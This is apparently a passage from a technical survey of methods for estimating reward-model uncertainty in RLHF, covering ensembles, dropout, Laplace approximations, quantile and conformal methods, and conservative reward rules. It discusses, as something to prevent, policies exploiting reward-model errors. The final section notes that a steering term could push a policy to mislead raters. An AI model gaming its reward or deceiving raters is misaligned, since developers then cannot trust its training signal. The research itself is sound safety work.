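Influence functions and the Bayesian linear head start from one trained model and calculate how far its scores could move. Most research on reward models has used the more direct method of training several models and measuring how much their scores differ. Other methods train one model to output a range of scores, or measure how far a response lies from the training data. Some of these estimate epistemic uncertainty, while others mainly estimate how much raters disagree.

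### Full ensembles

To build a full ensemble, developers train $K$ complete reward models on the same preference pairs with different random seeds. Some also give each model its own bootstrap sample of the pairs. If $r_k$ is the score from model $k$ and $\bar r$ is the average, the uncertainty is the standard deviation

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

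Disagreement among the members of an ensemble of $K$ models captures epistemic uncertainty, because the members fit the same comparisons and differ where those comparisons don't determine the score. Each member needs its own training run, and scoring a response takes $K$ passes. The weights of five models with 7 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, take up 70 gigabytes of memory.

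The spread of the members' scores reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each member's error has a standard deviation of 2, and 80% of its variance is common to all members. The members' scores then differ by a standard deviation of about 0.89, but the error of a five-member average has a standard deviation of about 1.83. Adding more members could not reduce this below about 1.79. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, training with a larger ensemble leads to the policy that is best for the biased average score.

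Shared pretraining is a major reason ensemble members make the same errors. A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, and training on a modest set of comparisons changes its internal representation of text relatively little. Members that start from the same pretrained model therefore represent an unfamiliar response in similar ways, and their scores for it tend to be wrong in the same direction.

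Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated this effect from that of the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five at each size differed only in the seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

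The 25 models differed much more over best-of-n choices. Models from other pretraining runs scored a model's top choice significantly lower than models from the same run did. For both summaries and assistant replies, two models from different runs chose different responses out of 16 more than half the time. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed misses much of this disagreement. Repeating the pretraining exposes more of it, but few developers can afford to do that for a large model. Even then, the ensemble members share an architecture, a source of text and a set of comparisons.

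### Centering the scores

The free constant in Bradley–Terry scores can differ from one ensemble member to the next, which distorts the spread. Suppose three models score two responses to the same prompt:

| | Response A | Response B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |
| Model 3 | −3.0 | −4.2 | 1.2 |

The differences have a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the models nearly agree. The constants raise the standard deviation of the raw scores for A to 4.5, which wrongly suggests severe disagreement. They also distort other ways of combining scores. If a cautious developer uses the lowest of the three scores, it always comes from Model 3 here, so the other two models have no effect. The median always comes from Model 1.

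Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants by adding a small penalty to the loss for each preference pair:

$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2$$

For a pair with a gap of 1, the penalty is zero when the scores are 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles. But the penalty applies only to training pairs, so the constants can drift apart again on new prompts. Developers can also take each model's score for a response and subtract its score for a fixed reference response to the same prompt. The spread of these differences is meaningful for any prompt, although it includes uncertainty about the reference response. Models trained on ratings of single responses have no free constant and don't need centering.

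### Ensembles with a shared backbone

Developers can avoid training a complete model for each ensemble member by having the members share one pretrained language model, the backbone. In the version that needs the least compute, they freeze the backbone and train several small networks, called heads, on its features. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. On a backbone that outputs 4,096 features, these heads would together have about 11 million weights, and the backbone would need to process each response only once.

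The heads can weigh the features differently, but they can't disagree about anything the features omit. If the backbone gives the same features to a sound argument and a subtly flawed one, each head gives both arguments the same score, so the spread in scores doesn't help detect the flaw.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also lets the members change the features. It leaves an original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

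$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, $A$ and $B$ together have 131,072 entries, or 0.8% of the original matrix. An ensemble stores one backbone and several such adapters. This saves memory but little scoring time, because each adapter changes the hidden layers and so needs its own forward pass. *RewardUQ* trained ensembles of eight adapters, but only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute required.

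Adapters have a particular tendency to resemble one another. Training starts with $B$ at zero, so every member begins with exactly the same hidden layers. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that ordinary adapter ensembles gave poor uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too alike. They stack the members' $A$ matrices into one and reward a high value of

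$$\frac{\|A\|_*}{\|A\|_F}$$

The numerator is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The ratio is high when the rows point in many directions. For four rank-16 adapters whose rows all have the same length and are perpendicular within each adapter, the ratio is 4 if the adapters are identical and 8 if all 64 rows are perpendicular to each other.

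The diversity term makes the members' weights differ, but this doesn't guarantee that their scores differ on the right responses. The rest of the loss depends only on the members' average score, so members can disagree in ways that cancel out without raising the loss, even on responses that the training data covers well. The size of the spread therefore depends partly on how strongly developers reward diversity.

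### Monte Carlo dropout

In Monte Carlo dropout, developers score the same response many times, each time with a random mask that switches off some of the network's units, and use the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* applies 20 masks just before the final layer of a language model trained by direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The score is based on how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the reference model. Developers need to train only one model and rerun only the layers after the mask.

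Researchers usually interpret the spread as epistemic uncertainty, but a linear head shows how loose the connection can be. If dropout removes each feature with probability $p$ and scales up the rest to compensate, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \theta_j^2 z_j^2$$

The number of training pairs does not appear in this formula. In the earlier example with two responses, a dropout rate of 10% gives a standard deviation of 0.67 for response A, which has forty pairs, and 0.80 for response B, which has four. The Bayesian estimate for B was 2.20. If B had 4,000 pairs and the fitted weights were the same, the dropout estimate would still be 0.80. In deep networks, training with dropout also shapes the weights, so the spread may track coverage better than it does here, but its size still depends directly on the dropout rate.

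### Laplace approximations beyond the last layer

A Bayesian linear head treats the backbone's features as certain. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns et al., 2024) extends the Laplace approximation to adapter weights, so the estimate also reflects uncertainty about the features. Yang and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model with LoRA. The variance of a score, $\Lambda = g^\top H^{-1} g$, has the same form as for a linear head, but $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights and $H$ is the Hessian for those weights. The formula treats the score as linear in the weights near their fitted values. Yang and colleagues note that this linear approximation commonly predicts better than drawing weights from the Laplace approximation's normal distribution and running the network with them.

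The method leaves the original scores unchanged and needs only one training run, but each uncertainty estimate takes a gradient as well as a forward pass. The full Hessian for an adapter with millions of weights would have trillions of entries, so practical versions must approximate it. Like an influence estimate, the result misses variation between training runs.

Yang and colleagues also combine the method with ensembles. They assume that the members' errors are independent, which gives the average of $n$ members a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \Lambda_i$. If five members each have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 0.45. Shared pretraining makes independence doubtful. The formula also has no term for disagreement among the members, so the result is 0.45 whether their five scores are identical or far apart.

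### Models that output a mean and a variance

A reward model can also output two numbers for each response: a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, added such a head to language models with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on HelpSteer 2, a dataset of ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and verbosity, with a mean and a standard deviation for each quality. Apart from a constant, the loss for one rating $R$ is

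$$\log s + \frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2}$$

Over many similar responses, this is lowest when $\mu$ is the average rating and $s$ is the standard deviation of the ratings. If half the raters score a blunt reply 0 and half score it 4, the best values are $\mu=2$ and $s=2$. A thousand more ratings in the same proportions would leave $s$ at 2, so $s$ measures aleatoric uncertainty.

Nothing in the loss makes $s$ large on responses unlike the training data. Suppose raters disagreed about blunt replies but agreed about polite ones, and no reply in the training data was longer than 200 words. The head can then learn to predict a large $s$ for blunt replies and a small $s$ for polite ones. A polite reply of 3,000 words may therefore get a small $s$, which indicates a confident score, even though raters never saw a reply close to that length.

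The predicted variance can also rise on unfamiliar input. Lou and colleagues used multiplication problems with random numbers as a stand-in for unfamiliar material, and their model's average variance was much larger on these than on ordinary training examples. The head can therefore extrapolate in the useful direction, at least for one unusual kind of prompt. The test is weaker evidence about overrated responses, since the three example answers they print are all correct.

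The choice of loss matters too. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random score from the predicted distribution and minimizing its squared distance from the rating. The expected loss is then

$$(\mu-R)^2+s^2$$

which always falls as $s$ shrinks. Their predicted spread became very small during training and stopped tracking disagreement, although this version ranked responses more accurately. They used the likelihood loss wherever they needed uncertainty estimates.

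To capture epistemic uncertainty as well, they trained an ensemble of three such models and used two signals from it. The first is the largest gap between any two members' scores. The second is the largest variance that any member predicts, which they describe as covering both kinds of uncertainty. The two can differ sharply. If the members predict means of 1, 3 and 5, each with a tiny variance, the gap is 4 but the largest variance is tiny. Adding the variance of the means to the average predicted variance would reflect both kinds of uncertainty.

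Such heads are easier to train on ratings than on preference pairs. *RewardUQ* explains that noise in the two scores smooths the Bradley–Terry curve and pulls probabilities toward 50%. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, a gap of 3 gives a preference probability of about 82%, compared with 95% without noise. A noiseless gap of 1.5 also gives 82%, so the labels for one pair can't distinguish a large, noisy gap from a small, noiseless one. The head has to learn the difference from patterns across many pairs.

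### Quantile models

A normal distribution has one peak, so it fits badly when raters form two camps. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, predicts quantiles, the values below which given shares of the ratings fall. For a rating $R$ and a predicted quantile $q$ at level $\tau$, the loss is

$$\tau\,\max(R-q,0)+(1-\tau)\,\max(q-R,0)$$

At $\tau=0.05$, a prediction one point too high has a loss of 0.95 and a prediction one point too low has a loss of 0.05, which pushes the prediction toward the low end of the ratings. If nine raters give a response 4 and one gives it 0, the mean is 3.6, but the 5% quantile is 0. A developer who wants to avoid very bad answers can therefore give extra weight to the low quantiles.

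Dorka predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes, using 361 linear regressions on features from a frozen 8-billion-parameter model. Training takes little compute because the large model computes the features only once, but the regressions require absolute ratings. A small network trained on preference pairs then weights the attributes based on the prompt, and the final quantiles are weighted averages of the attributes' quantiles. This averaging assumes that the attributes rise and fall together. If raters who find a response more helpful also find it less safe, the combined rating varies less than the averaged quantiles imply.

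Dorka describes the result as aleatoric uncertainty. The quantiles for a response unlike the training data are extrapolations, like the predicted variance in a mean-and-variance model, so they can lie close together despite the lack of data.

### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a coverage guarantee. In the simplest version, developers set aside $n$ rated responses that the reward model has not trained on and compute the error for each, which is the absolute difference between its score and its rating. They take the error at rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$, counting from the smallest, and use it as the half-width of every new interval. With 99 responses and a coverage target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest error. The method adds almost no computation, but it needs fresh ratings.

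The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the set-aside responses and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest past error with at least 90% probability. This holds even if the reward model is poor, because its large errors make the interval wide. But the 90% is an average over responses, so the interval can be too narrow for a whole category of them.

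Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a quantile model to vary the interval width. The predicted quantiles divide the rating scale into $K$ segments, each with about the same share of the ratings. For each set-aside response, they take the narrowest block of one segment, then of two neighboring segments, and so on, and record how many segments it takes to cover the actual rating. A high percentile of these counts sets the number of segments in every new interval. Segments are wide where the quantile model predicts scattered ratings, so those responses get wide intervals.

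The calibration step sets only that one number, and the rest of the width comes from the quantile model, so an unfamiliar response can still get a narrow interval. Pan and colleagues prove that coverage for individual responses approaches the target as the data grow. The proof assumes that the quantile estimates converge to the true values and that each response's ratings have a single peak, which isn't the case when raters split into two camps.

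A policy under training violates exchangeability because its responses differ from those developers set aside. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as covariate shift, and argues that even unlimited comparisons from the original policy may not yield the best reward model for the later one. Selecting the highest-scoring response can also break the coverage guarantee, even without further training. Suppose an interval fails on 5% of ordinary responses, always because the reward model overrates them, and these responses outscore all the others. Among 50 responses, the chance of at least one such failure is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Best-of-50 would then select a failure, so coverage for the selected response would be 8% instead of 95%. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shifts during policy training may make their intervals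 less reliable.

Some conformal methods correct for a known shift by weighting each set-aside response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these ratios are usually hard to compute for sequences, though models that generate text one token at a time are an exception. Even with exact ratios, the correction fails when the shift is large. At a KL divergence of 10 nats, a typical new response has a weight of about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, while 1,000 set-aside responses have an expected total weight of only 1,000. The new response then has about 96% of the total weight, and a 90% interval becomes infinitely wide.

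Recalibrating during training can limit the drift, but the guarantee still weakens with any change since the last calibration. *Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes explicit terms for this drift in its error bound, but its method limits policy updates and does not estimate reward uncertainty. Recalibrating a reward interval would also require new ratings of the policy's latest responses.

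### Distance from the training data

Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses. They also note that ensembles underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They warn that dropout may fail in the same way, and recommend research on methods that directly represent the shift away from the preference data.

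The Mahalanobis distance is a simple measure of this kind. If $m$ and $S$ are the mean and covariance of the training responses' features, it is

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-m)^\top S^{-1}(z-m)}$$

With one feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If training summaries average 40 words with a standard deviation of 10, a 400-word summary has a distance of 36. The calculation needs one pass through the model and one stored matrix. A Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that bases its predictions on similarity to training examples, can build distance into the score itself. The variance of its predictions grows with distance from the training data, up to the level set by the prior. Exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, so large datasets require approximations.

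An unusual response can still have an accurate score, so penalizing distance can discourage good answers of a new kind. Distance can also miss gaps in the comparisons. Suppose half the training pairs contain two French responses and half contain two English ones. French responses are then close to the training data, although no pair shows whether raters prefer French or English. The Bayesian linear head would detect this gap because it uses the differences within pairs. Distance also depends on the backbone's features, so it can't detect unusual properties that those features don't capture.

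### Signals and blind spots

| Method | Signal | Uncertainty captured | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Spread across separately trained models | Epistemic | Errors that all members share |
| Shared-backbone ensemble | Spread across heads or adapters | Epistemic, in part | Errors from the shared backbone |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread across random masks | Epistemic, loosely | Amount of supporting data |
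| Laplace over adapters | Variance from curvature at the fitted weights | Epistemic | Solutions far from the trained model |
| Mean and variance | Predicted variance | Aleatoric | Unfamiliar responses |
| Quantile model | Gaps between predicted quantiles | Aleatoric | Unfamiliar responses |
| Conformal interval | Width set by past errors | Both, without separating them | Responses from a changed policy |
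| Distance measure | Distance from training features | Epistemic, indirectly | Errors on familiar-looking responses |

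## The theory of caution under an uncertain score

An uncertainty estimate affects training only once developers choose a rule that uses it to change the reward. Most such rules are conservative, or pessimistic: they lower, limit or withhold reward where the score is uncertain. Under certain assumptions, a policy trained with a conservative rule provably performs almost as well as the best policy that the comparisons cover well. The rule can also keep the policy from learning good responses of a kind that raters never saw.

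### Uniform and targeted caution

Because a KL penalty takes no account of how well the data support a score, it can limit the damage from an overrated response only by also limiting the benefit from accurately scored ones. Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability, and the reward model badly overrates the first:

| | True value | Score | Standard deviation of score |
|---|---|---|---|
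| Response 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Response 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Response 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The reference model's average true value is 1.43. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy gives response 1 a probability of 60%, and the average true value falls to 1.07. Raising $\beta$ to 5 brings the average back to 1.36, but no value of $\beta$ takes it above 1.43, because the response with the highest score is the worst one.

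With $\beta$ still at 1, subtracting half the variance from each score gives 1.00, 1.98 and 1.78. The probability of response 1 drops to 17%, and the average true value rises to 1.67. The subtraction helps only because the overrated response has the high standard deviation. If its standard deviation were also 0.2, the subtraction would lower all three scores equally and leave the probabilities unchanged. A KL penalty still limits the harm from errors that the uncertainty estimate misses, which is a reason to use both.

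Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, build the caution into the KL penalty itself. They weight each response's log ratio by the variance $\sigma^2$ of its score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] \le \varepsilon$$

Raising the probability of a response uses up much more of the allowance $\varepsilon$ when its score is uncertain than when it is well supported. Banerjee and Gopalan also compared variance-weighted and unweighted limits on policy change in a simulation with 1,000 reward values. When the variances ranged from 3 to 100, both methods had an average return of about 4.64, but the standard deviation of the return was 0.04 with weighting and 0.13 without. When the variances ranged only from 70 to 100, the standard deviation was 0.12 with weighting and 0.14 without. Weighting therefore helps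 only if uncertainty differs substantially between responses.

Their formula for the ideal policy needs a correction. It makes a response's probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, so adding 10 to every score on a prompt would change the policy. It shouldn't, because the zero point of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary and the shift leaves the original problem unchanged. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one replaces $r(x,y)$ in the exponent with $r(x,y) - c(x)$, where $c(x)$ is a constant that shifts along with the scores.

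### The lower confidence bound

A lower confidence bound is a score minus a multiple of its standard deviation. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a guarantee for policies that maximize such a bound. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum $\theta^{*\top} z$ of known features, and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. With $d_i$ again denoting the difference between the two feature vectors in pair $i$, the coverage of $n$ comparisons is

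$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top + \lambda I$$

Apart from the factor $1/n$ and the missing weights $p_i(1-p_i)$, this is the Hessian of the Bayesian linear head. Zhu and colleagues first show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; f, \qquad f = C\sqrt{\frac{m+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n} + \lambda B^2}$$

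Here $m$ is the number of features, $B$ is a limit on the size of the true weights, $C$ is an unspecified constant, and $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ over the range of possible scores. The true weights therefore lie around the fitted ones, in an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions where many pairs differed and wide elsewhere.

The method then gives each policy the lowest value it could have for any weights in the ellipsoid. If $\bar z_\pi$ is the policy's average feature vector and $v$ is a fixed reference vector, this value is

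$$\text{LCB}(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top(\bar z_\pi - v) - U(\pi), \qquad U(\pi) = f\sqrt{(\bar z_\pi - v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\bar z_\pi - v)}$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest lower bound, $\pi^*$ the truly best policy and $V$ the true value, measured relative to $v$. When the true weights lie in the ellipsoid, every policy's true value is within $U(\pi)$ of its estimated value, so

$$V(\hat\pi) \ge \text{LCB}(\hat\pi) \ge \text{LCB}(\pi^*) \ge V(\pi^*) - 2U(\pi^*)$$

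The first inequality holds because the bound is a valid lower limit, and the second because $\hat\pi$ has the highest bound. The third holds because the estimate for $\pi^*$ can be too low by at most $U(\pi^*)$, and the method then subtracts another $U(\pi^*)$. The cautious policy therefore falls short of $\pi^*$ by at most $2U(\pi^*)$.

This limit depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy. For a policy that maximizes the plain score, the same reasoning gives a limit of $U(\pi^*) + U(\hat\pi)$, and maximizing the score tends to select a policy with a large $U$. If $U$ is 0.2 for the best policy and 5 for a policy that writes strange text, the cautious method loses at most 0.4, while the plain method could lose up to 5.2 if it selects the policy that writes strange text.

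Zhu and colleagues also show that plain maximization can fail however much data there is. They construct a problem with four responses in which plain maximization has an average loss of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n > 1$, while the cautious method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A simpler case suggests how this can happen. If a poor response appears in only one comparison, however large the dataset, and has a 25% chance of winning it, the fitted score will favor that response a quarter of the time. More comparisons between the other responses don't help, but a lower confidence bound would avoid the poor response because there is so little data on it. In a simulation of the four-response problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, both methods used the same fitted weights, but only the cautious policy approached the best one.

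### Coverage, linearity and the size of the bound

The guarantee is useful only if the comparisons cover the best policy. If that policy relies on a feature that never varied within a training pair, $U(\pi^*)$ stays on the order of the feature's largest possible effect, even with unlimited comparisons of the same kind. The proof also works with any other policy in place of $\pi^*$, so the cautious policy will still nearly match the best of the well-covered policies, though these may be much worse than the best policy overall.

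Linearity is a strong assumption for a neural network. A reward head on a frozen backbone is linear in the backbone's features, but the theorem also requires the true reward to be a weighted sum of those features. If the backbone doesn't represent the flaw in an argument, no ellipsoid contains weights that produce the true reward. Zhu and colleagues extend the error bound to nonlinear rewards, but their extension adds a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and doesn't shrink with more comparisons. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

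The theorem also doesn't give developers a usable width for the interval. The width $f$ grows in proportion to $1/\gamma$, which is about 22 if score differences can reach 3 and about 405 if they can reach 6, and the constant $C$ is unknown. Developers therefore have to choose the multiplier on the standard deviation by experiment. The theorem does establish the form of the penalty and the rate at which the loss falls, and Zhu and colleagues show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same coverage.

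Zhu and colleagues see their result as support for the ordinary KL penalty too, since staying near the original policy can keep responses within the range of the data. Whether it does depends on how developers collected the comparisons. In the earlier example, no pair compared a French response with an English one. If the original model writes in both languages, the trained policy could switch between them with only a small KL penalty, even though the data contain no evidence that raters would approve.

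### Uncertainty in the difference between two scores

The scores of responses A and B affect the ideal policy's choice between them only through the difference $r_A - r_B$, so the relevant uncertainty is that of the difference:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r_A - r_B) = \mathrm{Var}(r_A) + \mathrm{Var}(r_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_A, r_B)$$

One pair of scores can be less certain than another and still have a more certain ranking, because the ranking depends on the difference between the scores. If two scores have standard deviations of 3 and a correlation of 0.98, the standard deviation of their difference is only 0.6. For two uncorrelated scores with standard deviations of 1, it is 1.41.

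The reference vector $v$ lets Zhu and colleagues take this into account. In their example, one prompt has two responses, with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparing the responses gives information only about the second feature, so the uncertainty in the score of $(1,1)$ grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches zero. If $v$ is $(1,0)$, subtracting it from $(1,1)$ leaves $(0,1)$, whose uncertainty factor is at most 1. Subtracting $v$ never changes the ranking of policies by plain score, but it can turn a useless guarantee into a useful one. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

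In the earlier example, a feature that depended only on the prompt added 9 to the variance of both responses. A penalty based on the standard deviation then distinguished less between A and B, because adding the same amount to two variances brings their square roots closer together. With a penalty proportional to the variance, the extra 9 lowers both scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. Neither penalty accounts for the covariance between A and B. Banerjee and Gopalan rule out this covariance by assuming that the errors in different responses' scores are independent, which is a poor fit for a reward model that scores all responses from the same learned features.

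Zhu and colleagues' bound also applies to the policy's average feature vector, so unusual features in responses to different prompts can cancel out. Penalizing each response separately is stricter. If a policy writes unusually long answers to half the prompts and unusually short ones to the other half, its average length is normal. The policy-level bound then subtracts little for length, but separate penalties would lower the reward for every answer.

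### Three ensemble rules from one expression

With an ensemble, developers can use the average score, subtract a multiple of the variance from the average, or use the lowest score. Coste and colleagues tested all three rules in training, with the multiple of the variance as a free setting. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues showed that all three follow from a single expression, as limits or as an approximation.

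They treat the reward for a response as a random quantity with distribution $p$, which for an ensemble gives each member's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary replaces $p$ with a distribution $Q$ that makes the reward as low as possible, but pays a KL cost for departing from $p$:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

To solve this, let $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and define $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Expanding the KL divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ gives

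$$\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) = \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) + \mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\log Z$$

The adversary's total is therefore $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta \log Z$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary's best choice is $Q^*$, and the resulting reward is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

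Expanding the logarithm in powers of $1/\beta$ gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\kappa_3$ the third central moment, which is negative when the distribution has a long tail of low scores. As $\beta$ grows, every term after the first vanishes and only the mean remains. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the lowest score dominates the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$, and $\tilde r$ approaches that score. Stopping after the second term gives the variance rule, with $1/(2\beta)$ as the multiple. This is exact if $p$ is a normal distribution, because all the later terms are then zero.

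If eight of ten reward models score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1, the mean score is 1.4 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| $\beta$ | Exact expression | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

At $\beta = 1$, the adversary raises the combined weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%. The exact value is lower than the variance rule's because the variance doesn't reflect that the disagreement comes from a few low scores. At $\beta = 0.25$, the variance rule gives −1.80, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores, whereas the exact expression can never fall below the lowest score.

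Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because a few members give poor estimates of everything beyond the variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members. The exact expression also tends to be too high when computed from few members. At the small values of $\beta$ common in training, the variance rule can penalize far too much, and a single low score can almost entirely determine the exact expression.

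Using the same $\beta$ for the KL penalty and the adversary is a simplification that removes a setting, but Hahami and colleagues note that the two coefficients have different roles and need not be equal. Tying them also makes the uncertainty penalty very sensitive to the size of the uncertainty. At $\beta = 0.1$, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.2 points and makes the response about 7 times less likely than an equally good one with a certain score. If the standard deviation were overestimated as 0.4, that factor would rise to about 3,000.

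### Caution as a choice

The same paper derives a rule that rewards uncertainty. It treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a response is optimal, after shifting the rewards so that the highest possible one is zero. Averaging this probability over the uncertain reward and applying Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, gives an effective reward of

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta\,\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

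For a normal distribution this is $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, so the variance now raises the reward. In the ten-model example at $\beta = 1$, the optimistic value is 1.79, compared with a mean of 1.40 and a cautious value of 0.43. Suppose the reference model is as likely to write this disputed response as a second one that all ten models score at 1.0. The ideal policy would write the disputed response 2.2 times as often as the agreed one under the optimistic rule, 1.5 times as often under the mean and 0.56 times as often under the cautious rule.

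A developer who only wants to maximize expected reward minus the KL penalty has no reason to adjust the reward for uncertainty, because that objective is linear in the reward and only the mean affects it. If the distribution $p$ correctly described what the developer should believe, selecting high means would not lead to systematic disappointment, since a correct mean would already discount scores with weak support. The case for caution therefore depends on a further judgment. Developers may think that a bad response does more harm than an equally surprising good one does good, or they may distrust the ensemble because its members share errors.

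### Rewards that anticipate retraining

The rules so far treat the reward model as fixed. But developers often collect labels on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model, so the policy's behavior affects how future reward models will score it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses influence functions to add this effect to the reward. Alignment collapse is the paper's term for a cycle in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces those errors.

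They model the process as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by fitting the policy's outputs. If the policy makes an output slightly more likely, that output gets slightly more weight in the next round of reward training. The influence function $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(x,y)$ gives the resulting shift in the reward model's parameters. Multiplying this by $\bar g$, the average gradient of the score over the policy's outputs, gives the change in the policy's average score. A policy that took retraining into account would therefore maximize the effective reward

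$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \bar g^\top H^{-1}\nabla \ell(x,y)$$

The second part is the steering term, which standard training omits. For preference pairs, it becomes an average over the responses that raters compare with the policy's output.

The term is easiest to interpret if the reward model learns a true value $U(x,y)$ by minimizing half the squared error. The loss gradient is then $(r-U)\nabla r$. If we also replace $\bar g$ with the gradient for the output itself, the correction becomes

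$$-(r-U)\;\nabla r^\top H^{-1}\nabla r$$

For a linear head, the second factor has the same form as the Bayesian variance $z^\top H^{-1} z$. The correction is therefore the overestimate multiplied by a measure of how little the data support the score. Unlike an uncertainty penalty, it depends on the direction of the error, lowering the reward for overrated outputs and raising it for underrated ones.

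To avoid inverting the Hessian, Gauthier and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix. This is the approach of TracIn, a method that estimates influence from gradients alone. The correction simplifies to

$$-(r-U)\,\|\nabla r\|^2$$

Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix discards the information about coverage. With the Hessian from the earlier example, the factor for response B, whose feature varied in only four pairs, is about 11 times the factor for response A. With the identity matrix it is only 2.25 times as large, which reflects only the size of the features.

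Both formulas contain the true value $U$, which developers don't know. Gauthier and colleagues therefore also propose an estimate based on how a response's score changed between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowered the score, the response was probably overrated.

The exact steering term also rewards any output that shifts the future reward model toward higher average scores, which developers may not want. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this includes outputs that push the reward model toward overestimation. They argue that the full objective is still self-correcting, which is plausible when labels are accurate and retraining moves scores toward the truth. If the policy can influence the labels, the same term would encourage it to mislead the raters.

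### Tests of the steering correction

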